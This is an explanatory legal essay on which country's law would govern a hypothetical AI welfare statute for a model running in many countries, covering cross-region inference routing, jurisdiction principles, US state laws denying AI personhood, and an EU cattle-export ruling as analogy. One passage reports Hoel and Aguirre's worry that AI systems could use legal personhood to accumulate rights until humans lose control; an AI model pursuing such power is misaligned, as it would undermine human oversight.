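# Which state's welfare law governs an AI model running in many countries at once

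## How one model runs in several countries, and how states claim authority over it

AI welfare is the idea that some artificial intelligence systems may have interests of their own, so that people could wrong them by treating them badly. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any present system has such interests. If a legislature came to believe that one does, it could pass an AI welfare statute, a law that protects an AI system for its own sake by limiting what people may do to it, much as cruelty laws protect dogs.

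No state appears to have an AI welfare statute in force. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, contains no provisions on the welfare or moral status of AI systems, as the law student Alex Busterna observes in *AI Welfare and the Law*. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and some U.S. states have declared AI non-sentient. So the first AI welfare statute, if one is passed, will probably bind people in one country while the same model keeps running in others under different laws or none.

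Courts and legislators deal with cross-border matters by looking for a connecting factor, a fact that ties the matter to one state's law. When someone kicks a dog, this factor is easy to find because the person and the dog are in the same place. A large language model can run as thousands of copies in several countries at once, for a company in one of them and users in others. The locations of the copies, the company and the users are all possible connecting factors, and they lead to different states.

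### From a file of numbers to a reply

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how people may use it. During training, the developer's computers adjust a very large set of numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored in a file that can be copied exactly, so the weights in Frankfurt are identical to those in Texas.

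The weights do nothing until a data center loads them from storage into the memory of its chips, which then carry out the arithmetic that turns a user's text into a reply. An instance is one running copy of the model, handling one conversation or task. The cloud operator is the company that runs the data center, and it may be the developer or a separate business such as Amazon or Microsoft.

Suppose a user in Munich types a question into an app built on such a model. The app sends the text to the developer or to a cloud operator, whose software picks a data center with free capacity. The chips there produce a reply piece by piece (a process called inference), and the reply goes back to Munich. The second question matters more for the law, because different servers can answer it, even on another continent. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers working with its Claude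 models, describes the company's interface as stateless by default, meaning that the app sends the full conversation again with each request. (A feature now in testing can hold the conversation on Anthropic's side, but only until five minutes after the last request.) The servers that take the second question can therefore answer it without any data from the servers that took the first.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through a service named Bedrock. When a customer picks the "global" option, Bedrock can send each request to any supported commercial region (a cluster of data centers in one area) in the world. The access rules in AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* list the region for this kind of routing as "unspecified", so the customer does not name the possible destinations. Under the default setting in Anthropic's *Data residency*, Anthropic's direct service may also run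 each request in any available geography.

Servers in two different countries can thus answer successive questions in one conversation. It is harder to say how often this happens. Operators have a reason to keep a long conversation on the same machines, because those machines can reuse the processing they have already done on the earlier text.

Customers can often pin the work to a place, usually at a price. Anthropic offers one alternative to global routing, inference in the United States only, at 1.1 times the standard rate, so a customer who buys from Anthropic directly cannot ask for Germany. AWS has a single-region option, which AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends for strict compliance needs. It also sells routing within a geography such as the US or the EU, and global routing for about 10 percent less than that. Microsoft has a similar range. (Some states also demand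 local processing by law.)

A model pinned to one geography can still run under several legal systems. Microsoft's EU zone covered nine countries in May 2026, including Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, and Microsoft may add more regions without prior notice. For one Claude model, AWS routes requests under its EU option to data centers in Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland or Germany. Under the American option, requests can cross state lines. In an example from AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a request that starts in Virginia can run in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. If a German statute applied to chips in Germany, only pinning the model to a single region would settle in advance whether the statute covered a given reply.

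AWS logs the region that processed each request, and Anthropic's interface returns a field with the geography where inference ran. But AWS keeps its log in the region where the request started, so if a request started in Ohio and ran in Frankfurt, the proof that German law applied would be in Ohio.

A legislature would also have to decide what its statute protects, and that choice affects where the protected thing is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates that philosophers have proposed for the "mind" in a language model, if there is one. The model itself is an abstract function, fixed by its design and weights, so it has no location. A physical instance is the hardware that runs the model over some period, and it does have a location. But a single chip can process several conversations at once, and one conversation can pass through many chips. The philosopher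 David Chalmers gives the example of a first step in New York, a second in Texas and a third in California. The virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. It comes closest to the definition of an instance given above, and the paper counts it among the three strongest candidates, along with two that tie the mind to a persona, a stable character that the model adopts.

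Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, argues that the text of the conversation and the shared weights connect its steps too weakly for one subject to last throughout. If anything here is conscious, he thinks, it is either the physical implementation or a single pass of the text through the network. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward far more than the text. In one mid-sized model, they say, a prediction made after 100 pieces of text draws on 64,000 separate channels of information from them.

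The dispute matters in practice to a legislature writing a law tied to territory. Such a law suits Birch's view, since a single pass happens in one place and ends almost at once, but it works poorly for a virtual instance, which can cross a border between replies.

### An invented case: 10,000 instances in three countries

A California company trains a model in Texas and runs 10,000 instances of it: 5,000 in Ohio, 3,000 in Germany and 2,000 in Saudi Arabia. Ohio has declared AI non-sentient, Saudi Arabia has no rule, and Germany has passed a law that forbids treating models in a certain way. The company treats all 10,000 instances that way.

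Although the legal scenario is imaginary, its geography is ordinary. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reports an October 2023 census of the six largest cloud operators, which found AI chips for rent in 22 cloud regions in the United States, two in Germany and one in Saudi Arabia. The newest chips, which are best suited to training, were mostly in the United States, while many other countries had only older chips, which are more useful for running finished models. Given this distribution, one would expect models to be trained in one country and used in another. The numbers have certainly changed since then; Amazon announced that its first Saudi region was on track to open in December 2026.

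For any one of the 10,000 instances, a lawyer could point to at least six places:

- Where the chips run. This is Ohio, Germany or Saudi Arabia, and with global routing the split of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 holds only for the moment at which someone counts.
- Where the weights are. Every data center that runs the model needs a copy, so this factor mostly repeats the previous one, with the developer's own stored copies added.
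- Where the developer decides how to treat its models, and in which countries to run them. In the example, that is California.
- Where the developer is incorporated. Also California here, though many American companies have their legal seat in Delaware and their managers somewhere else.
- Where the training took place. Texas, and no later routing can change it.
- Where the user sits. This could be anywhere. The user in Munich may be talking to an instance in Ohio.

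The cloud operator's home state is a seventh if the operator is a separate company. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing or planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects by number, but 48 percent by investment value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects. Still, an American company may well operate the machines that run an instance in Germany, which would give the United States a second link to that instance, in addition to the developer.

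### Making rules, hearing cases, compelling obedience

International lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. The American Society of International Law takes its definitions from the Restatement of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an unofficial but influential summary by American jurists. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's ability to make its law apply to certain persons or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its ability to bring persons or things before its courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is its ability to compel obedience or punish disobedience.

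Jurisdiction to enforce is much the narrowest of the three. A state that has good grounds to prescribe a rule for conduct abroad still needs the other state's consent to enforce it there. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, quotes the classic statement from the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The best-known breach came in 1960, when Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, in Argentina and took him to Israel. The UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. Israel's courts still tried him, which shows that a state can apply its law to conduct abroad and try the accused even when it had no right to arrest him where it did.

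In the invented case, German inspectors may enter the data center in Frankfurt but not the one in Ohio, whatever the German statute provides. If Germany fined the company for its conduct in Ohio, it could collect only from the company's assets in Germany, unless an American authority chose to help. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors conclude more generally that states with the chips on their soil are better placed to impose rules on AI than states without them. Richardson and colleagues caution that whether a claim of any kind leads to control depends on enforcement power, existing agreements between states, and whether the company cooperates.

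### What gives a state a claim

An extraterritorial rule is one that a state applies to conduct outside its territory. According to the current Restatement, quoted in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024), a state may make such rules if it has a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. Five grounds for such a connection matter most here.

| Ground | Ordinary example | Where it points in the invented case |
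|---|---|---|
| Territory: persons, property and conduct inside the state | France punishes a theft in Paris, whatever the thief's passport | Germany for 3,000 instances, the United States for 5,000, Saudi Arabia for 2,000 |
| Nationality: the state's own citizens and companies, wherever they act | The United States taxes its citizens who live abroad | The United States, for all 10,000 |
| Effects: conduct abroad with a substantial effect inside the state | Germany acts against a price-fixing deal made abroad that raises prices in Germany | Perhaps any state where users sit |
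| Protection: conduct abroad against the state's security or other fundamental interests | A state prosecutes foreigners who forge its banknotes abroad | No state, on the facts given |
| Universality: a short list of crimes that concern all states | Any state may try a pirate | No state at present |

The Restatement lists a sixth ground, harm to the state's nationals abroad. It would matter only if a state began to treat a model as one of its nationals.

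Territory is Germany's best basis for claiming authority, and a strong one for the 3,000 instances in Germany. Objecting that it made every decision in California would probably not help the company, because states also claim authority over acts that begin abroad and finish at home (lawyers call this objective territoriality), and those decisions took effect on instances in Frankfurt.

Germany has a much weaker claim to the other 7,000. It would need an effect inside Germany, and it is hard to identify one. A user in Munich who talks to an instance in Ohio gets an ordinary reply, and if the treatment harms anyone, it harms the instance in Ohio. German voters may find the treatment repugnant, but if repugnance counted as an effect, every state could legislate for every other. A German legislature could try to get around this by basing jurisdiction on the use of a model's output in Germany.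 The AI Act already does something similar for other purposes, covering providers outside the Union when people use their systems' output inside it.

Nationality has the widest reach of the five grounds. The United States could forbid the treatment for all 10,000 instances because an American company controls them, but in the example it does not want to. The grounds in the table belong to nations under international law, so they can't simply be applied to an American state such as California or Ohio. The US Constitution is the main limit on how far one American state may regulate what happens in another.

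The universality principle covers crimes that states have recognized together, such as genocide, torture, piracy and the slave trade. One country could not add the mistreatment of AI to that list by passing a welfare statute, even if mistreating a mind is wrong wherever it happens.

Criddle thinks even the conventional grounds allow too much. He argues that each people has a right to determine the law that governs it at home, and that a foreign state violates this right when it imposes norms the people never accepted, even if the state can show a genuine connection. He says that mostly powerful states and blocs impose such norms, and one of his examples is the EU's regulation of how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. He makes exceptions for a state's own nationals abroad and for norms the affected people has already accepted, for instance by treaty.

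Criddle acknowledges that most international lawyers do not go this far. But an AI welfare statute would be a hard case for anyone who takes the objection seriously, because no treaty covers the subject. If Germany applied its law to the 2,000 instances in Saudi Arabia, it would be doing what Criddle condemns. An American law that applied to the California company abroad would be easier to defend on his terms, since the United States would be regulating its own national.

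### The presumption that statutes stop at the border

A state that is allowed to regulate conduct abroad might not have done so in a particular statute. Many statutes have no wording on whether they apply abroad, so courts have to decide. Courts in some countries presume that the legislature meant to govern only its own territory. The International Law Commission attributes this presumption to respect for other states' affairs and to practical considerations.

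The US Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Foreign investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange sued under American securities law, arguing that part of the deception had taken place in Florida. The court ruled against them because it found no clear sign that Congress meant the provision they relied on to apply abroad. It read the provision as concerning purchases and sales of securities in the United States, so deception in Florida was not enough.

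*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the method in two steps. A court first asks whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If it does not, the court identifies the statute's "focus" and applies the statute only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

Suppose Congress passed an AI welfare statute that forbade the treatment, without specifying where it applied. The statute would cover the 5,000 instances in Ohio. Whether it covered the 5,000 in Germany and Saudi Arabia would depend on its focus. If a court decided the focus was how American companies run their models, it could find the relevant conduct in California and apply the statute to all 10,000. If the court decided the focus was what happens to each instance, the relevant conduct took place in Frankfurt or Riyadh, and the statute would not apply there. The second reading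 seems to better fit a law meant to protect the system for its own sake. *Morrison* also gives it some support, since the investors in that case relied unsuccessfully on conduct in the United States that led to a transaction abroad.

Congress could avoid the problem by writing one sentence into the statute, as the German legislature has done in competition law. The 1998 version of Germany's competition act expressly covers restraints of competition that have effects in Germany, even when they result from acts done elsewhere.

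## US state laws that declare AI non-sentient

The declaration that the invented case attributes to Ohio comes from a real bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. Representative Thaddeus Claggett's bill would make AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It has not passed and probably won't this year. Trau (2026) reported in early November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that AI bills generally were unlikely to pass before the legislators' December deadline.

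Four US states have passed laws on legal personhood for AI, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties, which corporations have and animals generally lack. None of these laws states whether an AI system can feel anything, although some states are often reported to have declared AI non-sentient.

### Four laws and a run of bills

Idaho enacted the first of these laws in March 2022. It denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the first draft lacked the word "nonhuman" and had no exception for companies, so it could have been read to deny personhood to humans and to corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee about an orangutan that had received personhood in another country and would supposedly keep it after moving to Florida. Liebman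 calls the sponsors' examples apocryphal, but Nichols's story raises a real question about whether a legal status travels with its holder. Idaho's law rules out personhood "in the state of Idaho", which doesn't clearly settle that question.

Utah's law is clearer. Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity may not grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, and "recognize" seems to cover a status granted elsewhere. The ban applies to courts, local councils, agencies that make rules, and the Legislature.

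North Dakota (2023) and Tennessee (2026) did less. North Dakota's legislators replaced a proposed prohibition like Idaho's with a general definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traced that law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. Tennessee's sponsors first wanted to exclude machines from the legal meaning of "life" as well as "person", according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The Senate's amendment, which LegiList reproduces, kept only the rule that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, hardware or machines.

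The Tennessee bill, SB 837, became law, though sources disagree. The bill tracker FastDemocracy shows that it had become Public Chapter 781 by April 28, 2026, and the law firm Orrick includes it in a list of Tennessee's AI laws.

By September 2026, legislators in 12 states had introduced such bills, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), but only these four states had enacted one. Oklahoma's House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that the bill cleared a Senate committee in April. It then died in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), though its sponsor, Cody Maynard, may try again. Missouri and Wisconsin considered declarations of non-sentience much like Ohio's. In September, James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would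 ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported a new proposal from Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, which would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

### The text of the Ohio bill

Ohio's bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. The definition applies whether or not people call the system artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, so the bill's declaration that AI is non-sentient would cover future systems as well as present ones.

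After declaring AI non-sentient, the Ohio bill bans granting any AI system personhood or considering it to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill doesn't specify who must refrain from considering this. The ban would apply to courts and agencies that apply Ohio law, but presumably not to philosophy professors in the state.

Most of the other provisions are about people. An AI system could not marry, own property or manage a company. Its owner or user would be responsible for harm it caused, and a developer could be liable for defects in its design. Owners would also have to supervise any system that might affect human welfare, property or public safety. The bill protects developers from liability for mere misuse by others, and it protects parent companies unless a claimant proves certain abuses.

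An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. In the invented case, that would include the California developer and probably the cloud operator. Nothing in the definition limits it to people or machines in Ohio, although an Ohio court might presume such a limit. The declaration of non-sentience, however, applies only under the laws of Ohio.

### Would such a law stop a welfare rule?

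A state can deny personhood to a being and still protect it. Idaho denies personhood to AI and nonhuman animals in the same sentence, yet it also has a law against animal cruelty. An AI welfare statute could likewise impose a duty on the developer and have a prosecutor enforce it. The model could not sue in its own name, and Idaho placed the personhood law in the part of its code on who may be a party to a civil case.

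Utah's wording could cause more trouble, because it defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or other person. On what Liebman describes as the orthodox theory, anything with a legal right or duty is a person. If a welfare statute gave a model a *right* not to be treated in some way, a judge who held this theory might conclude that the statute had granted personhood. On the rival "bundle theory" of the legal scholar Visa Kurki, a person needs a large enough cluster of rights, duties and powers, so animals, which have only a few, remain nonpersons. Drafters could avoid the dispute by imposing a duty on companies instead of giving the model a right. The Utah Legislature could also amend or repeal its own law, since one legislature generally can't bind the next, but a city council can't change state law.

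A declaration of non-sentience would be a bigger obstacle to protecting AI. If an Ohio statute protected "sentient beings", judges would have to exclude AI, and a city ordinance based on model suffering would contradict state law. The legislature could still reverse the declaration. It could also pass some protective rules without reversing it, because a rule against cruelty need not depend on the victim's feelings. Liebman notes that many early American cruelty laws aimed to protect public morality and the owners' property. Ohio could similarly ban the abuse of chatbots on the ground that it makes people crueler to each other. Such a rule would not be an AI welfare statute in the sense used here, though the instances would be treated the same as under one.

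A legislature would have to forbid AI welfare rules expressly to rule them out altogether. None of the four enacted laws does this, and neither does the Ohio bill. The closest example is a 2020 Florida law that bars only local governments from granting legal rights to plants, animals or bodies of water. The state passed it after residents of one county tried to establish rights for two rivers.

### The case for these laws

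The sponsors' most practical argument is about liability. Maynard wanted to make sure "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", he said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agreed in the same article that personhood for software would let its makers argue they were not responsible for it.

Companies have tried to avoid liability for chatbots, but so far mostly without claiming that the chatbot is a person. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that it offered a service, so the law on defective products did not apply.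 The judge accepted neither argument. OpenAI made a similar free-speech argument in another suicide case. None of these defenses requires the chatbot to be a person, so a ban on personhood would not have removed them. Froomkin thinks it would help more to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

AI Frontiers adds that the bans change little for now, because AI systems have no rights or duties under existing law. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood later. That could backfire if an autonomous system caused harm and no human was at fault, since some scholars think such a system should own property that victims could collect from. AI Frontiers concedes that it is unclear whether owning property would make the system behave better.

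Claggett also argues on religious grounds that only humans are made in the image of God, so AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". This argument supports a permanent declaration, but it will not persuade people who don't share its premise.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a more developed case against personhood. They separate two ways of becoming a legal person. Humans are "natural" persons because, on their account, each is a single conscious subject who lasts over time and can suffer or be happy. They think today's neural networks are probably not conscious, given their architecture. They argue that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness, and that the swarm-like way frontier systems run makes the problem worse. Among the 10,000 instances in the invented case, for example, it is hard to identify one lasting subject or settle on any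 other number.

The law treats corporations as "juristic" persons because doing so is useful. Hoel and Aguirre fear that AI systems would use this status to gain further rights until humans lost control. For example, Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that if AI systems could vote, they would soon outnumber humans because they can be copied. He is most worried about proposals in Delaware for companies run entirely by AI, through which the AI would gain many of a person's rights.

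This is a serious argument for denying personhood, but it gives little support to Ohio's declaration. Hoel and Aguirre leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness and recommend that developers build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for it as possible. Hoel presents this as a way to be morally consistent in denying personhood. Such a design would be unnecessary if a statute could settle whether AI is conscious. Their objections to votes and property also don't apply to a rule that only forbids a company to treat its models in a certain way.

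### Laws without an end date

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, objects that none of these laws has a sunset clause (a date when the law expires unless legislators renew it) or provides for scientific review. Rost grants that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He proposes a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

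Legislators can repeal these laws, so he overstates his case when he writes that they close the question permanently. But repeal takes a majority that wants to spend time on the subject, while a sunset clause forces a vote. The sponsors would also give up very little under his proposal, because the liability rule would stay in force for ten years and they could then argue for renewal.

Utah's law is also being challenged in court. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), a group that seeks legal rights for animals, sued in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had usurped the courts' authority to develop the common law, the body of law that judges make case by case. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the suit because the group lacked standing and wanted judges to make policy. In *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, Davis replied for the group that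 it was not asking the court to rule on nonhuman rights. The case was still pending in June 2026. A victory for the group would let Utah judges consider personhood for AI again, but it would not make any AI system a person. The ruling would rest on Utah's constitution, so it would not directly affect other states' laws.

### Ohio's declaration and the German claim

If Ohio passes the bill as written, its courts would consider the 5,000 instances there non-sentient, and the company could keep treating them as before.

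The declaration has no legal effect on the 3,000 instances in Germany. A German court would apply German law to decide whether the statute protected them, and the declaration applies only "under the laws of this state." It would also carry little weight as evidence, because the Ohio legislature would not have examined any particular model.

The company could mostly obey both laws. Ohio would permit the treatment but not require it, so the company could stop it everywhere without breaking Ohio law. The laws could conflict if the German statute forbade shutting down or altering a model, because Ohio's bill would require owners to keep "proper oversight and control measures". This would be a problem mainly if one state applied its rule to instances in the other.

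The declaration would matter more if Germany tried to regulate the instances in Ohio. Criddle's objection to imposing norms on a people that never accepted them would be stronger, because Ohio's legislature would have rejected the norm outright. If Germany sought help from an Ohio court, the company could also cite the declaration as the state's public policy.

Neither law supplies a local rule for the 2,000 instances in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, but Liebman notes that the government never released documents to support this, and the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

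### Must other American states follow Ohio?

The US Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the public acts, records and court proceedings of the others. The Supreme Court reads this requirement loosely for statutes. In *Pacific Employers Insurance v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1939), a Massachusetts company's employee was injured while working in California, and the Court let California apply its own compensation law instead of the Massachusetts one. California could therefore treat models as sentient under its own law even if Ohio declared them non-sentient, and Ohio would not have to adopt California's view.

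The Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause gives states less room to reject each other's final court judgments than each other's statutes. If a private plaintiff won damages in California under an AI welfare statute, and the California court had jurisdiction, an Ohio court would generally have to honor the judgment even though Ohio rejected the principle behind it. The clause covers only American states, so it would not require Ohio to honor a German judgment.

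Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI system as a director or manager of any corporation, but American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs. If Delaware allowed AI to run companies, an Ohio court would have to decide whether the ban applied to a Delaware company doing business in Ohio.

Congress could override all of these state laws. The White House has urged it to preempt state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and President Trump has ordered a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". According to the HPPR story, Maynard doesn't believe his Oklahoma bills would have gone against the president's wishes, partly because none of them sought to regulate how businesses use AI. A state AI welfare statute would regulate that use, so it would be more exposed to federal preemption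 or challenge than a ban on AI personhood.

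## Cattle trucked from Germany to Uzbekistan: welfare rules that reach beyond the border

Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, worried that an orangutan could carry a foreign legal status with it to Florida. European Union law already protects animals across borders, even if the next country does not recognize that protection. Before cattle leave the EU on a long trip, the exporter has to show an official that the whole trip will meet EU standards, including the part outside the EU. This is a departure rule, which lets something leave a state only on conditions that continue to apply abroad.

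The leading case is *Zuchtvieh-Export* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that arose from a disagreement about rest stops.

### The trip and the refusal

In 2012 the company Zuchtvieh-Export hired two trucks to take 62 cattle from Kempten, in Bavaria, to Andijan, in Uzbekistan. The route ran about 7,000 kilometers through Poland, Belarus, Russia and Kazakhstan, and the trip was to last from April 23 to May 2.

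Regulation 1/2005, the EU's law on animal transport, lets cattle travel by road for up to 14 hours. They must then get at least one hour's rest, with water and if necessary feed, before travelling for up to 14 more hours. After that, the transporter must unload them, feed and water them, and let them rest for at least 24 hours.

For a trip like this the organizer also has to file a journey log, a form that starts with a plan of the route, the times and the stops. Zuchtvieh-Export's log listed two places of rest outside the EU, Brest in Belarus and Karaganda in Kazakhstan, with 24 hours at each. The stretch between them would take 146 hours, or just over six days. The drivers would stop to feed and water the cattle on the way but would not unload them. With the one-hour break included, the regulation allows 29 hours between unloadings, so the plan exceeded the limit about five times over.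 (The last leg, from Karaganda to Andijan, would take exactly 29 hours. It could have complied, but the log showed no stop on it.)

The town of Kempten, the responsible authority because the trip started there, refused clearance on January 30 and told the company to change the plan for the stretch between Brest and Andijan. The company failed to get an injunction and sued, and Bavaria's higher administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the regulation required. The Court answered on April 23, 2015, three years after the trucks were due to leave.

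### Three readings of one regulation

Zuchtvieh-Export argued that Kempten could check only the part of the trip to which the regulation applied, and that this part ended at the EU's border. The regulation's first article gave this argument some support, since it covers transport "carried out within the Community". The company also objected that there were few clean and sound stables further east, so unloading the cattle there might injure or infect them, and that the Russian authorities usually prohibited unloading.

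The town and the Bavarian public prosecutor replied that when cattle stay on the truck, nobody cleans the compartments, and nobody can inspect each animal or be sure that it drinks. They added that if a route lacked proper stops, the trip might not be possible.

The Court of Justice sided with the town. It noted that the EU treaties require the Union to pay full regard to animal welfare in its transport policy. It also pointed out that Article 1 of the regulation mentions checks on animals leaving the EU, and that Article 14, on checks before departure, expressly covers long journeys to non-EU countries.

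The regulation defines a "journey" as the entire transport operation from the place of departure to the place of destination. The organizer has to describe that whole journey in the log, including the stops in Kazakhstan as well as those in Poland. Under Article 14, the authority stamps the log only if it is "realistic" and "indicates compliance with this Regulation". If the log falls short, the authority can require changes. The authority in Kempten could therefore insist on the 14-hour rule all the way to Andijan.

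A duty to describe the foreign part of a trip doesn't by itself mean that part must meet EU standards. "Compliance with this Regulation" could also mean compliance only where the regulation applies, and where it applies was the point in dispute. To complete the argument, the court observed that neither the regulation's approval procedure nor its technical rules distinguish between trips inside the EU and trips that leave it.

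The court also rejected a compromise from the European Commission, under which only the general duties in Article 3 would apply outside the EU, such as using suitable vehicles and offering water, feed and rest at suitable intervals. Kempten would then have had to judge whether the planned stops were suitable without relying on fixed hours. The court noted that the regulation already lists the kinds of transport exempt from its detailed rules, mainly farmers moving their own animals over short distances or between seasonal pastures, and that exports are not among them. It added that border veterinarians must check that transport complies with the whole regulation.

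### When foreign law prevents compliance

A transporter cannot follow the EU's rules in a country that forbids it to do so. The Commission told the Court of Justice that it knew of no Russian law or practice against unloading cattle at rest stops, which undercut the company's claim. The court still addressed the possibility of such a conflict in paragraph 54 of its judgment.

If a transit country's law or administrative practice "verifiably and definitely precludes" full compliance, the authority may accept a different plan. That plan must still be realistic and, given the vehicles and other arrangements, protect the animals as well as the technical rules would. If Russia did ban unloading, for instance, an exporter might offer trucks with much more space and a way to water and inspect every animal on board, but the judgment doesn't specify what would be enough.

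This equivalence test applies only when foreign law or official practice prevents compliance, and the exporter must be able to prove that it does. A shortage of stables does not qualify, and in that case the court let the authority demand a route with enough stops. The test also does not apply merely because a country on the route has no welfare rule, since the lack of a rule does not prevent the exporter from complying.

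### A decision taken in Kempten

The German authority decides whether to approve the journey before departure, based on a plan, and sends no officials to Kazakhstan. The EU sets a standard for conduct abroad and enforces it on its own territory, where the authority can withhold its stamp.

Requiring permission before departure helps the authority a great deal. If Kempten had let the cattle go and tried to punish the company afterwards, it would have needed evidence from Kazakhstan. Instead, the company had to sue for permission, and it had no clearance while the courts deliberated.

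But a plan is only a forecast, and the court gave authorities some discretion to allow for the uncertainties of a long trip through other countries. There are few checks after departure. A veterinarian at the EU's exit point inspects the animals and the vehicle and takes the log. The transporter keeps a copy and has to return it within a month of the trip's end, unless the truck used a navigation system that recorded the trip. Kempten might therefore learn that a driver had skipped a stop in Kazakhstan, though mainly from the transporter's own records and after the cattle had reached Uzbekistan.

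A trip can also go wrong when nobody has cheated. *Costul ascuns al exportului de animale vii din România* (Paduraru, 2026), a press release against Romania's live exports, describes how the *Express M* left the port of Midia for Israel in February 2025 with about 2,400 cattle and 460 sheep. Its engines failed soon afterwards, and a voyage that should have taken five or six days took 15.

The EU had once made export subsidies for live cattle depend on how the trip was carried out as well as how it was planned. Officials checked afterwards whether the transporter had kept to the feeding and rest times. The Commission told the court that these checks had revealed no systemic difficulty in complying with the rules outside the EU. Zuchtvieh-Export had not applied for the subsidy, so Kempten could enforce the rules only by withholding its stamp from the journey plan.

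### Does a permit at home justify a rule abroad?

Jessica Lawrence, then a doctoral student at VU University Amsterdam, welcomed the ruling's likely benefits for animals. But she saw it as part of a trend of the court stretching the traditional idea of territorial jurisdiction so that the EU can regulate conduct in other countries.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Yves Bot, had recommended the opposite result. Lawrence recounts that Bot thought the ruling would in effect deputize foreign authorities to check compliance with EU rules. He also found it inconsistent with the treatment of imports, because a truck bringing animals into the EU must meet EU standards only once it crosses the border.

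The usual reply is that the rule isn't extraterritorial, since an authority in the EU grants or refuses the permit there. The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this technique "territorial extension", in which a state uses a link to its territory, sometimes a slight one, to regulate what happens elsewhere. Lawrence attributes the reply about permits to the court, but the court doesn't state it explicitly in the judgment. Zuchtvieh-Export had invoked the principle of territoriality, and the court decided the case on the wording of the regulation without discussing that principle.

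The reply is right about enforcement, and Bot's worry about deputizing foreign officials seems overstated, because the system can run without any Kazakh official checking anything. The rule binds an exporter that chose to start the journey in Bavaria, and it does not change Kazakh law. Even Criddle, who objects to imposing norms on foreign peoples, makes an exception for a state's own nationals abroad.

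The reply is too broad as a general principle, though. A state can attach any condition to a permit, so if all that mattered was where the permit was issued, Germany could refuse to let a truck leave unless its owner paid German wages in Brazil. The cattle rule is reasonable because the condition is closely connected to the permit. Both concern the same 62 animals on one continuous trip from Kempten through Kazakhstan.

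Other states may resist rules that reach beyond the EU's borders even when the EU's courts approve them. Lawrence compares the cattle ruling with *Air Transport Association*, in which American airlines challenged an EU charge on the carbon emissions of flights that landed in the EU, including emissions outside European airspace. The court upheld the charge because the EU applied it only at its own airports. After a strong international backlash, the EU suspended the scheme for such flights while it negotiated a wider agreement. Lawrence found no similar protest against the cattle ruling, perhaps because the burden fell mostly on companies exporting from Europe.

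### The stalled revision

In December 2023 the Commission proposed a new regulation, file 2023/0448, to replace Regulation 1/2005. According to The Brussels Times' *Live animal transport*, exports to non-EU countries would continue under tighter rules, with no limit on long trips by sea. The British Agriculture Bureau's *Progress stalls on welfare during transport proposals* (2023, later updated) reports that the Commission wants all journeys and rest stations in non-EU countries to comply with EU law. The proposal would thus write the result of *Zuchtvieh-Export* into legislation.

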